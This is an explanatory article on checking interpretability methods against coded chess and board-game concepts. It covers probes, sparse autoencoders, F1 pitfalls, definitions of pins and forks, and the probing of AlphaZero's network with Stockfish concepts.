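# Checking learned features against coded concepts in chess, Go and other board games

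## Checking a learned feature against a coded concept

A neural network that plays chess turns each position into long lists of numbers, called activations, with one list per layer, before it returns a move. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to know which patterns in the activations correspond to concepts a player would recognise. Examples include a knight on f3 and a pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. Several methods propose such patterns, but they always return something, even when it is meaningless. Chess, Go, Othello and Hex are useful for testing these methods because a short program can determine whether a given concept is present in a position, so researchers can check the methods' answers.

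### Why language lacks an answer key

Most of these methods come from work on language models, where no one has a full list of the model's features to check the results against. A model trained on a large part of the internet may have a pattern for sarcasm, for French legal prose or for something without a name. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so the field ranks its methods by proxy scores. Chanin audited six of these scores and advised against using two of them, because both could fall as training went on, which would give an untrained tool a higher score than a trained one.

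Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data to test how far a proxy measure can differ from what it stands for. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, added up about 20 at a time to make imitation activations, and tested whether four versions of the sparse autoencoder (defined below) could recover the directions. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as happens in real networks, all four versions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions.

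The weakness of artificial data is that no network learned anything to produce it. Another option is to restrict the language. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses controlled sentences, with an answer key that pairs grammatical positions with words, such as the verb position with "see". This makes it possible to check a real model against a real answer key, but only for very plain sentences.

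*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) argues for studying board games because they lie between artificial data and natural language. Its chess model learned from the text of 16 million human games. The model received only lists of moves, never a board, yet it predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain unless it keeps some internal record of where the pieces stand. Although nobody designed that record, anyone can work out what it should contain by replaying the moves. More recently, *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 93 labelled chess concepts to check the features found in Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of different strengths. It argues that low reconstruction error alone does not show whether the features capture any chess.

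### Coded concepts

The definition of a concept in this work is deliberately thin. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a study of the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, take a concept to be any function a user writes that maps the network's input to a number:

c(position) = a real number

Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as the total evaluation from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written rules for judging a position. Each such function is a coded concept, and a collection of them used as an answer key is a concept library. Karvonen and colleagues use only functions that return 0 or 1, which they call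 board state properties.

The function uses only the position, so the same code can check features from any layer of any network, at any point in its training. However, the library contains only the concepts that somebody thought of coding. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions, and a feature that matches nothing in the library may be noise or may be a chess concept that nobody wrote down.

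### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a coded concept from the activations of one layer. If z₁ to z_d are the activations, a linear probe computes

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe then passes the result through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into a probability. To fit the probe, a researcher runs the network on many positions (up to 100,000 for each concept in the AlphaZero study), uses code to compute the concept's true value in each one, and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until g(z) is close to that value. The network itself does not change. A layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, so McGrath and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the probe's weights, which drives most of them to zero so that the probe relies on only a small part of the layer. They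 then scored the probe on positions they had not used to fit it.

A good score can reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's. Every coded concept is a function of the input, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out whether a piece is pinned from any activations that preserve the position, even if the network never did. This is the main reason for keeping probes simple.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes on a language model can score by memorising. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had an arbitrary label, so that only memorising could help. A linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per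 cent. The two probes score almost the same on parts of speech, but the larger one could have reached most of its score by memorising. McGrath and colleagues included a similar check, a probe for a random number attached to each position.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language researchers catalogued many readable properties in this way, mostly between 2016 and 2019. It adds that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses.

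### Learning features without labels

A probe finds only what the researcher asks for. Dictionary learning starts from the activations alone. It rests on the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has dimensions, by giving each thing its own direction and having only a few active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of strengths f, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

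f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, a and b are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is one direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on each input. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, averaged over many activation vectors:

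‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features and so pushes most of them to zero on any input. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. In the chess model of Karvonen and colleagues, x has 512 entries and f has 4,096 or 8,192.

The formula does not refer to chess, so if feature 1,733 fires on pins and little else, nobody specified that behavior.

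A probe tests whether some weighted mixture of activations recovers the concept, while a dictionary test checks whether an unsupervised method has isolated it in one feature. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of an Othello model, describes the goal of the dictionary test as a one-to-one mapping between features and concepts. A concept can easily pass the probe and fail the dictionary test. Suppose thirty features each respond to one typical pin, such as a bishop on g5 pinning a knight on f6. A probe can add the thirty together and detect nearly every pin, while the best single feature detects a thirtieth of them. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the dictionary, because the network may treat the thirty patterns separately, and "pin" may be a grouping that people find convenient.

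### Precision, recall and F1

Comparing a feature with a yes-or-no concept requires a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. Karvonen and colleagues try ten thresholds, from zero to 90 per cent of the feature's maximum strength, and keep the best. Counting positions then shows how well the feature matches the concept. For example, 500 of 10,000 positions might contain a pin, and the feature might fire on 400 positions, 200 of which contain one.

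| | Pin | No pin |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 200 | 200 |
| Feature silent | 300 | 9,300 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, 200/400 = 0.5. Recall is the share of pins that the feature fires on, 200/500 = 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. It equals twice the number of correct firings divided by the sum of that same number, the incorrect firings and the missed pins, which gives 400/(400 + 200 + 300), or about 0.44.

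Plain accuracy would be useless here because a feature that never fired would score 95 per cent, the same as this feature, which agrees with the code on 9,500 of the 10,000 positions. F1 leaves out the 9,300 positions where the concept is absent and the feature doesn't fire, so a feature that never fires gets zero. The studies that grade a whole dictionary use the same counts, either by averaging the best F1 for each concept (coverage) or by rebuilding the position from features with high precision (board reconstruction).

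F1 has a trap of its own, at the opposite end. Consider a feature that fires on every position, and a concept present in a share p of them. The feature misses nothing, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, since that is the share of firings that happen to be right. The harmonic mean is therefore

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

| Share of positions with the concept (p) | F1 of a feature that is always on |
|---|---|
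| 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |

A feature that is active in every position carries no information, yet it scores an F1 of 0.52 against a concept that holds in 35 per cent of positions. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by calling every case positive. If a fraction p of n cases are positive and the classifier flags c cases at random, its expected F1 is 2pc/(pn + c), which rises until c reaches n. A researcher who searches over thresholds for the best F1 will therefore tend to pick out features that are nearly always on.

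The pin feature above scores 0.44, well above its floor of 0.10. On a concept present in half of all positions, the same score would be below the 0.67 that an always-on feature gets. The wording of a concept also affects the score, because F1 treats "yes" and "no" differently. If the player to move has a queen in 90 per cent of positions, an always-on feature scores 0.95 for "has a queen" and 0.18 for "has no queen", though the two concepts contain the same information.

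### What to compare a score with

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines an experimenter who gets a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One baseline, the score that an always-on feature would get, can be calculated. Judging the result also requires experiments to compare it with scores from the raw input, an untrained network and a supervised probe.

A probe on the raw input shows how much of the score is available without the network. In AlphaZero's case, a probe can count the pieces straight from the input, so success on piece counts in a later layer is very little evidence of learning. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) made this comparison in Othello, where a move turns over some of the opponent's discs. With squares labelled black, white or empty, a linear probe on the network's activations had an accuracy of 0.745, while one on a bare record of who had placed a disc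 where, ignoring the turning-over, reached 0.768. The network therefore seemed to add nothing. But when the labels changed to "mine" and "theirs" for the player to move, the probe on the activations reached 0.986 and the one on the record 0.808. Chess text contains similar shortcuts. Karvonen and colleagues found that features from the first layer of their model, which holds very little information about the board, could rebuild positions with an F1 of 0.52 if pieces still on their starting squares counted, but only 0.01 if they were excluded. The first figure was higher because most pieces have not moved early in a game.

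An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. It still mixes and spreads out the input, which alone can make a concept easier to detect. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on real and randomised language models and got similar scores for both in many settings. Korznikov and colleagues held parts of the dictionary at or near random values instead of randomising the model. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The difference between trained and untrained networks is much clearer in board games. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the concepts in language are already sparse in the text, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two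 pieces) need not be rare.

A supervised probe gives a rough upper bound on how well a single feature can be expected to match the concept. If a probe trained on the labels cannot find the concept, the lack of a matching feature is little evidence of a flaw in the dictionary. If the probe succeeds but no individual feature matches, the layer contains the information and the dictionary has not isolated it.

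In the chess model of Karvonen and colleagues, the best single feature for whether the player to move could give check has an F1 score of 0.54. The probe scores 0.93, so the information is in the network. But the best feature from an untrained copy of the network scores 0.52, which is what an always-on feature would get if about 35 per cent of positions allowed a check. The probe on the untrained copy scores only 0.19, but this gap comes from how the thresholds are set and doesn't mean that the untrained features are better than the probe. A probe of this kind normally predicts "yes" only when it puts the probability above one half, so when it has little information and the concept is present in a minority of positions, it predicts "no" nearly every time and has very low recall. The feature's threshold, by contrast, is chosen to give the highest F1.

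## How pins, forks and king safety are written as code

Researchers score each probe or feature by comparing it with labels from a program, so someone must first define what the program counts. The rules of chess define some concepts, but players use "pin" and "fork" in more than one sense, and the main studies chose different senses. King safety is a matter of degree, so its code needs weights as well as a definition.

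### Facts fixed by the rules

Some concepts, such as whether the player to move is in check or whether a knight stands on f3, have only one correct answer. Most of the concepts that Karvonen and colleagues use are of this kind. There are 768 for piece positions, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece (six for each colour) on each of the 64 squares. Another 128 cover the squares that the opponent threatens and the squares that the player to move can legally reach.

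Some of these facts depend on more than where the pieces stand. A player may castle only if the king and the rook have not yet moved. A capture en passant, in which a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it, is legal for one move only. The usual text format for chess positions, FEN, records both rights, so a function can compute the answer from the position. In the AlphaZero study, McGrath and colleagues also include labels that are 1 if a capture on a given square happened on the next move of the actual game. No function of the position alone can always return the right label, because two players can reach the same position and choose different moves.

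Even simple concepts can be described incorrectly. The same study's list describes doubled pawns as a file containing "one or more pawns" of a given colour, which is true in nearly every position. The code presumably tests for more than one.

### Pins to the king and pins to the queen

Only a bishop, rook or queen can pin a piece, because a pin needs an attack along a line. The chess training page *Pin (2 moves)* calls a pin absolute if the more valuable piece behind is the king, because moving the pinned piece out of the way would be illegal. Other pins are relative. A knight pinned to its queen can legally move, though the queen may be lost.

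An absolute pin is easy to code. The program takes the piece off the board and checks whether an enemy piece now attacks the king along that line. The Python library python-chess has a function for this. Coding a relative pin requires a table of piece values and several decisions, such as whether a bishop in front of a rook counts as pinned when another piece defends the rook, and whether a piece still counts as pinned if it can move away with check.

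McGrath and colleagues, in their AlphaZero study, and Karvonen and colleagues, in their chess dictionary study, count only pins to the king. McGrath and colleagues use a separate concept for each type of pinned piece on each side, while Karvonen and colleagues use one concept for the whole board. The chess site Lichess, which defines the labels for its training puzzles on its *Puzzle Themes* page, accepts any "higher value piece" behind the pinned one. The narrower definition excludes common pins such as a bishop on g5 holding a knight on f6 in front of the queen on d8.

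The AlphaZero study does include relative pins indirectly. One of the scores it takes from Stockfish, "queens", rates how well the queens are placed and penalizes a queen with a relative pin against it. If a network tracks such pins, a probe might therefore be better able to predict "queens", but not any of the concepts with "pinned" in their names.

The definition of a pin also affects other concepts. McGrath and colleagues do not count a fork if the forking piece is pinned. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of chess questions for language models, treats a piece pinned to its king as controlling no squares. Under the rules of chess, such a piece still keeps the enemy king off every square it attacks.

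### What counts as a fork

Lichess defines a fork as "a move where the moved piece attacks two opponent pieces at once." McGrath and colleagues require both targets to be worth more than the attacker. A knight can therefore fork only rooks, queens and the king, while a pawn can also fork knights and bishops. The paper has no concept for queen forks, although players often win an undefended rook by attacking it and the king with a queen. Karvonen and colleagues check whether the player to move has a fork on the opponent's "major pieces", which usually means queens and rooks in chess.

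None of these definitions requires the fork to win material. Suppose a white knight on c7 checks a king on e8 and attacks a rook on a8, but Black's queen on d8 can take the knight. The AlphaZero code would still label this as a fork, since the knight attacks two pieces more valuable than itself and isn't pinned. To check whether a fork wins material, the code would have to search through the replies, and a programmer would have to choose how many moves ahead to search and how much material is enough.

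Players also disagree about what a fork can threaten. In a Lichess forum thread, *Please consider adding puzzle theme "mate threat"*, one player objects to the fork label when one of the two threats is checkmate on the next move rather than the capture of a piece. A reply suggests defining a fork as a threat to two or more squares. Code that counts attacked pieces would miss a move that threatens one piece and checkmate.

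### Labels that depend on the solution

The Lichess puzzle labels could serve as a concept library, but they describe each puzzle's solution rather than everything in the position. The site lists 836,007 puzzles with a fork and 385,905 with a pin. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that a program assigns these themes by going through the solution move by move. Players' votes then refine them, according to *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026). A position could contain three pins and not get the label "pin" if none of them matters to the solution.

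This makes the labels good for sorting puzzles but awkward for checking features. A feature that detects every pin would appear to give false positives wherever the pin had nothing to do with the solution. Each puzzle is also stored with the position before the opponent's last move, so pairing that position directly with the themes labels the wrong position.

Detectors that are given a puzzle's solution as well as its position still require human judgement. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes Python detectors, modelled on the Lichess ones, that take a position and its solution and return yes or no. The first versions flagged themes that were present but unimportant, such as a promotion to a knight that the opponent captures at once. The team had to review the results by hand to filter these out.

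### One position with different labels

In one example position, White has a king on g1, queen on e2, bishop on g5, knight on f3 and pawns on e5, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, queen on d8, bishop on d6, knight on f6 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Black has just blundered by moving the bishop from e7 to d6.

Black's bishop move opened the line from White's bishop on g5, through the knight on f6, to the queen on d8. It also left Black's bishop and knight both under attack from White's pawn on e5. White can take the bishop, and after Black's queen recaptures, White has won a bishop for a pawn.

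| Definition | Label |
|---|---|
| Pin to the king (McGrath and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues) | 0 |
| Pin to any more valuable piece (Lichess) | 1 |
| One piece attacks any two pieces | 1 |
| The piece that has just moved attacks two pieces (Lichess) | 0 |
| An unpinned piece attacks two pieces worth more than itself (McGrath and colleagues) | 1 |
| Fork of two major pieces (Karvonen and colleagues) | 0 |
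| Fork that wins material | 1 |

Most players would say that this position has both a pin and a fork. The definitions in the chess dictionary study find neither.

### How a definition changes F1

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 positions contain a pin to the king, and that 1,500 contain a pin if any more valuable piece behind counts. (These numbers are invented for the example.) One feature fires on exactly the 500 positions with a pin to the king. It scores an F1 of 1 against the narrow definition. Against the broad one it has 500 correct firings, no incorrect ones and 1,000 misses, so its F1 is

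2 × 500 / (2 × 500 + 0 + 1,000) = 0.5

A feature that fires on exactly the 1,500 broad pins includes every narrow pin, but 1,000 of its firings are incorrect under the narrow definition, so its F1 is again 0.5. In general, if a share r of the broad cases meet the narrow definition, a perfect feature for either definition has an F1 of 2r/(1 + r) against the other. When only a tenth of the broad cases meet the narrow definition, F1 falls to 0.18. The same formula applies to an always-on feature.

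The loss can be larger when neither definition contains the other. Suppose 200 positions have a fork of two major pieces, 400 have a fork that wins material, and 100 have a fork that does both. A perfect detector of forks that win material would have an F1 score of (2 × 100)/(2 × 100 + 300 + 100), or 0.33, against the major-piece label.

A mismatch in definitions affects a supervised probe less than a dictionary feature. The probe trains on the labels, so it can learn whichever definition the researcher chose if the activations contain the information, while the dictionary feature stays the same. A difference in definition can therefore widen the gap between their scores, and may explain part of the low scores that Karvonen and colleagues report for pins and forks. Researchers could test this by scoring the same features against several definitions. Each extra definition would make a chance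 match among thousands of features more likely, so they would need to confirm the result on new positions.

### King safety as a sum

King safety has no agreed yes-or-no definition. In the forum thread *What is king safety?*, the chess programmer H. G. Muller says that the term usually covers both the shield of pawns in front of the king and a non-linear function of the number and value of the enemy pieces attacking the squares next to it. A rook on the seventh rank may endanger a king on the eighth, but programmers usually count it under rooks rather than king safety.

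"Non-linear" here means that attackers together count for more than the sum of their separate effects. If a program multiplied the number of attackers by their total weight, one attacker of weight 2 would score 2, and three would score 3 × 6 = 18.

Stockfish 8, released in 2016, has a king-safety score of this kind. According to McGrath and colleagues, it depends on the number and type of pieces attacking squares around the king, the strength of its shelter and the number of pawns nearby, with a penalty for a king on a side of the board without pawns. The engine computes the score separately for White and Black, and separately for the middle game and the endgame. The total for the middle game is

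king safety (total) = king safety (White) − king safety (Black)

Suppose White's middle-game score is −20 and Black's is −140, in hundredths of a pawn. The middle-game total is then −20 − (−140) = 120 in White's favour. Stockfish combines this with the endgame total according to how far the game has gone. If the endgame total is 10 and the position counts as halfway between the two phases, the combined value is 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 10 = 65. Stockfish code on a University of Vermont page handles other parts of the evaluation similarly. For mobility, space, threats and the king, it computes a score for the position and subtracts the score for the same position with the colours swapped.

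Mobility depends on the number of squares the pieces attack. Space depends on the number of safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, from the second to the fourth rank. These are two of 13 basic concepts, which also include material, pawns and passed pawns. Counting the versions by side and phase brings the total to 93, and McGrath and colleagues added 116 more, including the pins and forks.

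These weights are specific to one version of one engine. A May 2017 change to Stockfish's code, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170518-0119*, added part of the king-danger score to the endgame score. The description of the change calls the earlier king-danger score "a pure midgame term". A network that had learned to give weight to king danger in endgames would therefore have matched the Stockfish of late 2017 more closely than it matched Stockfish 8.

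McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8, an old version, because Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) had already compared its play with AlphaZero's at length, so the researchers could relate their results to those observations. Stockfish 8 also reports its separate scores, which makes it easy to use as a concept library. Later versions are stronger but less useful for this purpose. The encyclopedia article *Evaluation function* dates the first public release of a Stockfish derivative with a neural evaluation to May 2020, and the official engine adopted the method later that year. Such a network gives an overall evaluation without a separate score for king safety, and using it as the reference would mean checking one neural network against another.

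King safety is in the Stockfish library but not in the yes-or-no list of Karvonen and colleagues, although they drew on the AlphaZero study when choosing their concepts. Mobility and space are also missing from the list. F1 is computed from yes-or-no labels, so somebody would first have to choose a cut-off, such as a king-safety score worse than minus half a pawn. A looser cut-off would make the concept more common, which would raise the F1 of a feature that is always on. With the current list, a dictionary could contain an excellent king-safety feature that does not raise its score.

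### Generating concepts automatically

Writing a new library by hand for every game is slow. In *General Board Game Concepts*, Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) tried to define concepts once for many games, using Ludii, a system that describes board game rules in a shared set of keywords. The version they used has 428 concepts. Ludii detects some from the keywords alone. For example, a game has the concept "hop capture" if its rules combine a hopping move with the removal of a piece. Ludii computes other concepts by playing the game. In 10,000 random games of Havannah, a connection game on hexagonal cells, 73 per cent of wins came from closing a loop and 27 per cent from connecting regions of the board. Better players might produce different figures.

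Most of Ludii's concepts describe a whole game. "Checkmate", for example, applies to chess but not to Go or Hex. Because it applies to every chess position, a feature that is active on all of them would score a perfect F1 against it. Ludii can also attach concepts to single moves and positions, but pins and forks arise from the way the pieces move and are not named in the rules of chess, so there is no keyword from which to detect them.

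In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write the concepts instead, as Python functions that return yes or no. The method keeps a concept if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones, by more than one percentage point, and does not largely repeat an existing concept. Eight models produced 192 concepts for chess, and the method also worked for Go, draughts and shogi. The method selects concepts that help predict who is winning and does not aim to cover the ones players have names for. One concept, which compares the two sides' pins and similar attacks along lines, only just passed, with a difference of 1.16 points.

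The models also disagreed about definitions. Three defined a "material advantage" as a lead of at least one pawn and another required two, while a fifth accepted equal material if the player had more attacks on enemy pieces. Many of the functions combined several ideas, including 37 of the 44 from GPT-5.5. One of those 37 is true if the player has either a forcing way to win material or an active pair of bishops. If a feature inside a network matched that function, it would be hard to tell which chess concept the network had learned.

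## AlphaZero's chess network probed with Stockfish's concepts

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so nothing in its training favoured the ideas people use to explain the game. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether its network represented those ideas anyway. Their labels came from the library of Stockfish scores and custom concepts described above. They released a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in *PNAS* in 2022. Much of the later work on board games followed the study's method of writing the concepts as code, fitting a simple probe for each one at every layer, and repeating this for copies of the network saved during training.

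### The network and its training

AlphaZero combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result. The search explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone, so their results concern what it computes in a single pass, before any search.

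The network's input describes the board, the preceding positions and details such as castling rights. Twenty blocks then process it in turn, and each block adds its own output to the activations it receives:

z_(d+1) = z_d + f_d(z_d)

The study counts each block as one layer. A block has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total. After the last block, two separate parts of the network compute the move probabilities and the value.

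The network starts from random weights. As the program plays itself, the network learns to predict the result of the game and the move probabilities produced by the search. Training ran for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, and the researchers probed checkpoints, copies of the network saved along the way.

### Fitting and scoring the probes

The researchers took the positions from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. They computed every concept and every activation for each position and removed duplicates. They used the same human positions at every checkpoint because AlphaZero's own games change as it improves. With positions from self-play, a probe's score could have risen only because pins had become more common.

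For each continuous concept, such as king safety, the researchers used 100,000 positions to fit the probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Some concepts are rare, so the smallest training set had only 50,363 positions.

If g is the probe's prediction and c the true value of the concept, fitting the probe means making this quantity small:

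(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_16,384| + |b|)

The left term is the average squared error over the N training positions. The right term is the weight penalty mentioned earlier, known as an L1 penalty. It can reduce weights to exactly zero because it grows at the same rate for small weights as for large ones. The researchers chose λ separately for each probe, from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for continuous concepts and from 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no ones.

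The score for a continuous concept is the coefficient of determination, computed on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. For yes-or-no concepts the score is

s = 2 × accuracy − 1

Guessing is right half the time and scores 0, and a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.8.

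Balancing the cases removes the problem with F1 described earlier, because a probe that always predicts "yes" now scores 0 for every concept. But it also makes the scores look better than they would on ordinary positions. Suppose a probe for pins is right on 90 per cent of the positions with a pin and 90 per cent of those without, so that s is 0.8. In 10,000 ordinary positions, 500 of which have a pin, it would find 450 of the 500 but also wrongly report a pin in 950 others. Its F1 would be 900/(900 + 950 + 50), or 0.47. Scores from the AlphaZero study therefore cannot be compared with F1 scores from the dictionary studies.

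### What the controls rule out

For each concept, McGrath and colleagues drew a "what-when-where plot", a grid with the network's layers on one axis and training steps on the other. The colour of each cell shows the score of a separate probe.

The layer 0 edge of the grid shows the raw-input baseline described earlier, and the training step 0 edge shows the baseline from a network with random weights. For many concepts, both baselines are low and the score rises only with training.

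Probes trained to predict a random number attached to each position scored zero everywhere, but this control is weaker than the one Hewitt and Liang used on language models. In their control, a probe could memorise a word's arbitrary label and reuse it when the word reappeared in the test. Positions in this chess dataset do not repeat, so no probe could predict the random numbers for new positions, however much it had memorised. The control therefore cannot show how much of a concept the probe itself computes.

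The L1 penalty makes it harder to compare the network's layers with the raw input. A material count gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The probes could predict each side's total from the raw input, but the difference between the totals only after training, and better in deeper layers. The difference is a weighted sum over the pieces on the board, so a linear probe without a penalty could compute it exactly from the input. McGrath and colleagues infer that the penalty restricts the probe to a small part of the input, and that the later layers encode the difference compactly.

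The two totals are probably easier to predict because they vary more. A side starts with 39 points and can lose nearly all of them, so a rough count from some of the squares gives a high r². The difference between the totals usually stays within a few points, which a rough count would miss. A low score at the input can therefore mean that the concept is spread over many squares, even if it is simple to compute.

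### Why the input already contains every concept

When a concept depends only on the position, the network's layers can lose information about it but cannot add any. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. If C is the concept, Z₀ the input and Z₁ to Z₂₀ the activations of the layers, then

I(C; Z₀) ≥ I(C; Z₁) ≥ … ≥ I(C; Z₂₀)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By this measure the raw board contains at least as much information about king safety as any layer of AlphaZero.

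The preprint compares this with encrypting an image. The encrypted image contains the same information as the original, but a person can't see what it shows. Similarly, a layer can put information into a form that a limited class of functions can use. The published paper formalizes this with predictive V-information, which measures only the information that a given class of functions can extract. For linear functions, it is proportional to the r² of the best linear function.

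If the r² for a concept rises from 0.1 at the input to 0.7 at layer 10, the network has made the concept easier to read with a linear function. A probe powerful enough to run Stockfish's code would already have an r² of 1 at the input. So a claim that the network contains a concept is a claim about how easily the concept can be read with a particular kind of probe.

### Which concepts became readable

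In most of the plots McGrath and colleagues discuss, scores stay low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly over the first layers and level off around layer 10. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

| Concept | Where and when a probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Material of one side, by simple count | From the input and every layer, throughout training |
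| Difference in material, by simple count | After training, better in deeper layers |
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 steps |
| King safety | Sharp rise at about 32,000 steps |
| Player to move is in check | Rises over the first layers of the trained network |
| Player to move can capture the queen | Rises over the first layers, to a high score |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Rises throughout the network, to a high score |
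| Stockfish's threats score | Peaks in an early layer, then drops |
| Stockfish's imbalance score | Readable in early layers, worse in later ones |
| Pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Low even at its best |

The total score is the most surprising entry, since it combines all of Stockfish's other terms. The probes could hardly predict it early in training, but their scores began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000.

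The network's design partly explains the gradual rise with depth. Each block uses convolutions, which combine information only from neighbouring squares, so connecting a bishop on a1 with a queen on h8 takes several blocks. A probe can detect captures between nearby pieces in an early layer, and captures from farther away in later layers.

The score for a mate threat keeps rising after most others have levelled off. A mate threat is present when the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn, so the concept depends on a move that has not been made. The preprint concludes that the network looks at least one move ahead. The published version says only that one-step planning is "arguably encoded". That caution seems right, because a network could learn to recognise the patterns that allow a mate without working through the move.

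Probes predicted Stockfish's threats score relatively poorly, but this result is hard to interpret. The score adds up several kinds of threat, including undefended pieces and pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable. Probes were good at predicting the capture of a queen and the threat of mate, so the network may compute the individual threats but weigh them differently from Stockfish. The information may also be spread over too many activations for a probe with an L1 penalty to recover.

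In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, imbalance and Stockfish's material score peak in early layers and then fall sharply, so probing only the last layer would miss that the information was present earlier. Imbalance compares the numbers of each type of piece, for example by rewarding a pair of bishops over a bishop and a knight. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these quantities in intermediate steps and then discards them or encodes them in a non-linear form. Sadler and Regan had already argued from AlphaZero's play, in *Game Changer*, that it judges imbalances differently from Stockfish 8. After about 100,000 training steps, the later layers also became worse at predicting Stockfish's version of imbalance.

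Pawn concepts make up a disproportionate share of the low scores, and a few concepts stay near zero throughout. There are more pawns than any other type of piece, so a probe needs more non-zero weights to track them, which the penalty discourages. The low pawn scores are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

The study shows its results for pins and forks only as coloured plots, without printed scores. One of the eight plots in the published version's main figure is for a pawn pinned to its king, but the text does not discuss pins or forks separately. It describes a general pattern in "many" of the plots, which is not enough to tell how well AlphaZero's layers separate, say, knight forks from other double attacks.

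The levelling-off at layer 10 leaves half of the network unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers choose the move or compute something outside their library. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) is consistent with this. It examined a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero, and found that playing ability improved steadily from layer to layer, although the network's preferences among moves did not change steadily. That version is a transformer, a different architecture from AlphaZero's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

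### Errors that point to the label

Even the best probe for Stockfish's total score made some large errors. The researchers examined the 0.05 per cent of test positions, about 15 out of 30,000, where the probe at layer 10 of the final network had the largest squared errors. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

A typical case would be a half-finished exchange of queens. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's on d1, and White's rook is about to recapture. Black has a queen and White has none, so Stockfish's score puts White far behind. One move later, material is level. A probe that predicted a roughly equal position would have a very large error, though most players would also judge the position roughly equal.

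Stockfish's score can ignore an immediate capture, but Stockfish does not make this mistake in a game because its search follows exchanges to the end before applying the score. McGrath and colleagues hypothesise that AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures because AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange and rely on the network's evaluation there. This example was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint the researchers tried, not one they picked for its neatness. In the preprint, they also mapped the activations in two dimensions and found that the positions with the largest errors lay close together, so the network appears to represent them similarly.

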